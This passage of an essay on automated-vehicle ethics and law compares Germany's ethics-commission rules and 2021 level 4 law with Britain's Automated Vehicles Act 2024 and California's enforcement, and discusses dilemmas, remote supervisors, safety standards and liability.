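Under the fifth rule, designers should keep dilemmas from arising by having cars drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If a dilemma arises anyway, the seventh rule puts human life before animals and property. The commission saw that this could go wrong, for example if a car hits a road tanker and the oil spills. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should prevent the most harm in most cases.

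The ninth rule forbids any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several. The commission followed a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state may not use innocent passengers merely as a means to save people on the ground.

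Yet under the same rule, programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciles the two by noting that a designer programs the car years before a crash, without knowing who the victims will be. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest beforehand, including those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

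That condition is hard to meet. When the car between a truck and a cyclist moved towards the cyclist, it reduced the total risk but increased the cyclist's, so the commission's argument wouldn't justify the move. The members also disagreed about one case, where several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, gave an interview for the Technical University of Munich's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". However, even a simple rule to brake has foreseeable victims.

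The commission also rejects the kind of ban on human driving that Sparrow and Howard propose. It says that a general gain in safety can't by itself justify forcing people to use automated cars, because a free society lets people make some unreasonable decisions.

### What became law

In 2021 Germany legalised level 4 cars in areas that the authorities have approved. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system that aims to avoid and reduce damage. If the system can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must give human life "the highest priority". If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

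| Commission's rule | Place in the 2021 law |
|---|---|
| Avoid and reduce harm | In the accident-avoidance clause |
| Put human life before property | In the clause |
| Ignore age, sex and constitution | In the clause |
| Don't offset victims | Not in the clause |
| Don't sacrifice uninvolved people | Not in the clause |
| License only if harm falls compared with human driving | Not among the technical requirements |
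| Have an independent agency study the lessons | The authority that licenses the cars can collect their data |

The Bundesregierung explains that it didn't try to settle individual dilemmas because any list of them would have gaps. The result leaves a lot open. In Millar's tunnel, the car may not consider that the person in the road is a child, but the clause doesn't say whether to brake in the lane or hit the wall. Being a passenger isn't obviously a "personal characteristic" either, so the wording alone might allow a car that always protects its own occupants. (The constitution may not.)

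The priority for life applies only when the car can't avoid doing harm. If life outranked convenience in every decision, w, the weight on a collision in seconds of delay, would be infinite, and no car could ever pass a cyclist. Ordinary driving instead falls under the general duty to avoid and reduce damage, which doesn't specify how much delay a given reduction is worth.

When a driverless car can't continue, it must put itself in what German law calls a minimal-risk condition. The bill defined this by the safety of other road users and third parties. The definition now in force, quoted in the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), adds the safety of passengers and requires the car to stop in the safest place possible with its hazard lights on. A Waymo that stops in a freeway lane just past an entrance ramp would have trouble meeting that definition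 if it could have reached a safer place.

### Permission to cross the line

German law handles the stopped delivery truck differently from Waymo. The German federal government discusses nearly the same case, an obstacle in the lane beside a solid line. If a driverless car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter the minimal-risk condition, suggest a manoeuvre, and send data about the situation to a human technical supervisor. If the supervisor approves the manoeuvre, the car carries it out itself. The same procedure could let a car pass a traffic light stuck on red.

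The supervisor must be a human being rather than an organisation, but doesn't have to watch the car all the time and may supervise several, so the workload matters. If 1,000 cars each need approval twice a day and each decision takes a minute, that is about 33 hours of work a day, or a little over four eight-hour shifts. But if a crash blocks a main road and 50 cars need approval at once, five supervisors will take ten minutes to deal with them all.

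The rule is valuable because it lets a person reject a manoeuvre that reflects the designer's preference for speed but endangers an oncoming driver. The designer still determines which manoeuvres the car suggests and what the supervisor sees. If nearly every suggestion is fine, supervisors may also start approving them by habit, much as Uber's operator stopped watching a car that nearly always drove correctly.

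To guard against some mistakes by supervisors, the law requires a car to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and reject it if it would endanger somebody. This might have helped in Austin, where a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that there was no school bus with active signals. But the car had requested help because its system was uncertain, and a system that can't identify a school bus may not detect the danger of passing one.

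There is little experience to judge by. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) found in May 2026 that carmakers had not introduced level 3 or level 4 systems in significant numbers, though many German cities had trials of driverless public transport and some manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis that year.

### Careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024). Under the Act, the transport secretary must authorise a self-driving car before a company can sell or run it. The car must be able to drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. British law therefore allows for cars sometimes breaking a rule and leaves the government to decide how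 often is acceptable, whereas a German car must stop and ask before breaking one.

The Act also requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when judging whether a car is safe. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer with those vehicles than without them.

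The first aim is stricter than beating the average driver. British courts already judge careless and dangerous driving against the standard of a competent and careful driver. The second aim also covers the extra crashes that result when people take robotaxis instead of trains, even if the cars drive as safely as a careful human.

The principles aren't finished. The UK government asked for evidence between June and September 2025, according to *Automated Vehicles*, its later consultation on a draft. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reported in June 2026 that this consultation had opened. The consultation must involve representatives of businesses, road users and road-safety groups, so people outside the car get some say. The government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* puts the regulations needed for the full scheme in the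 second half of 2027. The government had also promised pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026 under separate permits.

### Safer overall, worse near cyclists

Suppose a careful driver and an AV have these records (the figures are invented):

| Crashes per 100 million miles | Careful driver | AV |
|---|---|---|
| With cyclists | 10 | 20 |
| All others | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

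If an AV has half as many crashes as a careful driver but twice as many with cyclists, its level of safety is clearly "equivalent to, or higher than" the careful driver's when measured by total crashes. A court would judge a human driver differently, because a driver can't excuse carelessly passing a cyclist by pointing to years of good motorway driving. The Act applies a standard for judging individual manoeuvres to a vehicle's general level of safety, without settling whether a strength in one task can make up for a weakness in another.

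PACTS (2024), a road-safety body that advises Parliament, reported that the government had promised, in the notes published with the bill, a principle on equality and fairness so that AVs wouldn't make things worse for vulnerable road users. The car in the table would fail such a principle, provided the final statement makes it a condition for authorisation rather than one factor among many.

Requiring the car to match a careful driver at *every* task would be going too far. Imagine a regulator that tests 50 tasks separately, and a car exactly as good as a careful driver at each. If bad luck makes it fail any one test 5% of the time, and the tests are independent, then

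chance of passing all 50 = 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

So a car that deserved to pass would fail 92% of the time.

Proving an AV's safety through road driving is also slow. The careful driver in the table hits a cyclist once in 10 million miles. A company would need about 30 million miles without hitting a cyclist to show with 95% confidence that its AV does no worse (the 3/n rule used for Tesla's rolling stops). A car exactly as good as the careful driver would manage that only about one time in 20, since it would average three such crashes over that distance. A regulator deciding before cars go on sale will therefore rely heavily on simulation and on models of a careful driver, such as Waymo's.

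A sensible compromise would be to apply the standard to the car's overall record and to each broad group of road users. Regulators could set separate minimum requirements for a few tasks where failure is especially dangerous, such as stopping for school buses or obeying police signals.

### Who answers for the car?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People normally deserve blame only for what they could control or foresee. The makers of a learning machine can't foresee everything it will do, its user doesn't control it, and punishing software achieves nothing. A driverless car might therefore kill somebody, and nobody could fairly be held responsible.

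In a 2015 article, the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin worried that holding manufacturers fully liable could deter them from building cars that would save lives. They thought it would be fair to give the person in the car a duty to intervene only while people can realistically prevent crashes, which stops being true once cars no longer need supervision. They preferred to make users responsible as a group, because everyone who rides in an AV imposes the same kind of small risk and it is just bad luck whose car hits somebody. All users would share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million users shared the cost of 20 crashes at £5 million each, every user would pay £100.

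This is a fair way to pay victims, but it gives manufacturers little reason to improve. If users pay £100 whichever car they choose, the company with the worst software loses nothing. The scheme needs somebody who can recover the compensation from a manufacturer at fault.

Both countries let victims get compensation from an insurer. In Germany, the keeper, meaning the person or company that runs the vehicle, is liable for the damage it does even without being at fault, including when the software fails. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The technical supervisor is liable for negligence, and the manufacturer for a defective product. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages consider victims well protected and think it is harder to divide the cost between insurers and manufacturers. In Britain, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an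 accident while driving itself, and lets the insurer claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

The British Act's biggest change is to criminal responsibility. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that drivers won't be held responsible while the car is in self-driving mode. This immunity from prosecution covers how the car drives, but the person in the driving seat must still take over when the car issues a valid request, and remains responsible for things like insurance. If the car needs nobody in that seat, a licensed operator handles maintenance and breakdowns. The company behind the self-driving system is accountable to the regulator for how the car drives, and commits an offence if it hides or falsifies safety information. Rafaela Vasquez wouldn't have had this immunity in Tempe, because she was supervising an unfinished test car. But the Act would stop a company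 from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming the customer for not watching it.

Some harm will remain for which nobody deserves blame. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compares it to a death caused by an airbag that inflates when it shouldn't. The death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it took all reasonable precautions. That seems acceptable as long as somebody compensates the family and somebody is required to fix the airbag.

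The gap is also narrower than Matthias suggests. Uber's engineers didn't foresee Elaine Herzberg's death, but they chose the one-second braking delay and knew that people jaywalked. Even when a network learns a bad behavior by itself, the company chose the training data and tests. These choices may be spread over hundreds of employees, none of whom did anything terrible, which is a good reason to put the duty on the company.

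### A notice instead of a ticket

Under the California law in force since July 2026, police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car commits a violation. The matter then goes to the DMV, which controls the permits.

That is probably better than sending the company an ordinary fine. Suppose an illegal U-turn saves a robotaxi two minutes, worth about 67 cents at $20 an hour, and police catch one in 10,000. With a $250 fine,

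expected fine per U-turn = $250 ÷ 10,000 = 2.5 cents

A company that cared only about money would keep making the turn. A human driver faces the same odds, but also fears being pulled over and getting points on her licence. The DMV can learn from a series of notices that a fault affects the whole fleet and restrict every car at once, as it did on freeways in November, but the system still depends on an officer seeing the violation. German law also requires the keeper to store data on near-crashes, unplanned swerves and the supervisor's interventions, even if no officer saw them, and to give the data to the licensing authority on request.

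US federal regulators have mostly intervened after a problem has occurred. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA investigates and seeks recalls when something goes wrong. The House of Representatives passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but it never became law.

International rules are also incomplete. A United Nations road-safety forum agreed in 2018 that driverless cars are compatible with the main road-traffic treaties if a person, inside or outside the car, can switch the system off. UN working groups have been drafting common technical rules, but in May 2026 the German parliament's research service still said the lack of harmonised rules appeared to be the main obstacle to selling these cars widely. The EU approved level 4 cars only in small series of up to 1,500 a year.

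### How much the law decides

Legislatures sometimes set an exact figure. Since 2020 Germany's road code has required motorists to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town and 2 metres elsewhere. Human drivers often misjudge the distance or ignore the rule. A driverless car has to follow the code and can measure the gap, so on a narrow road it waits until there is room to pass. Here the argument for AVs works with the legislature's values in place of the designers', and cyclists get the space that the law has long required but drivers often haven't left.

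The German code also tells drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children. Under that rule, a robotaxi outside the school in Santa Monica couldn't have relied on the 25 mph limit alone. But an engineer still has to decide whether being ready to brake means driving at 17 mph or 10 mph, and the British standard of a "careful and competent" driver doesn't specify a speed either.

The law mostly sets minimum requirements and leaves the remaining choices to designers. It improves on those choices most where designers have the least commercial reason to choose well, such as how much room to leave for people who will never be customers. The law is also slow to change. Four years passed between the German commission's report and the 2021 law, and the British scheme will take at least three years from Act to full operation, while Waymo can change how its whole fleet drives within weeks.

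Regulators who can demand information will therefore matter as much as the statutes. German manufacturers already have to describe their system and show the licensing authority how they assessed its risks. The authority could also ask how much room the car leaves a cyclist when it is between the cyclist and a truck, and ask again after every update.
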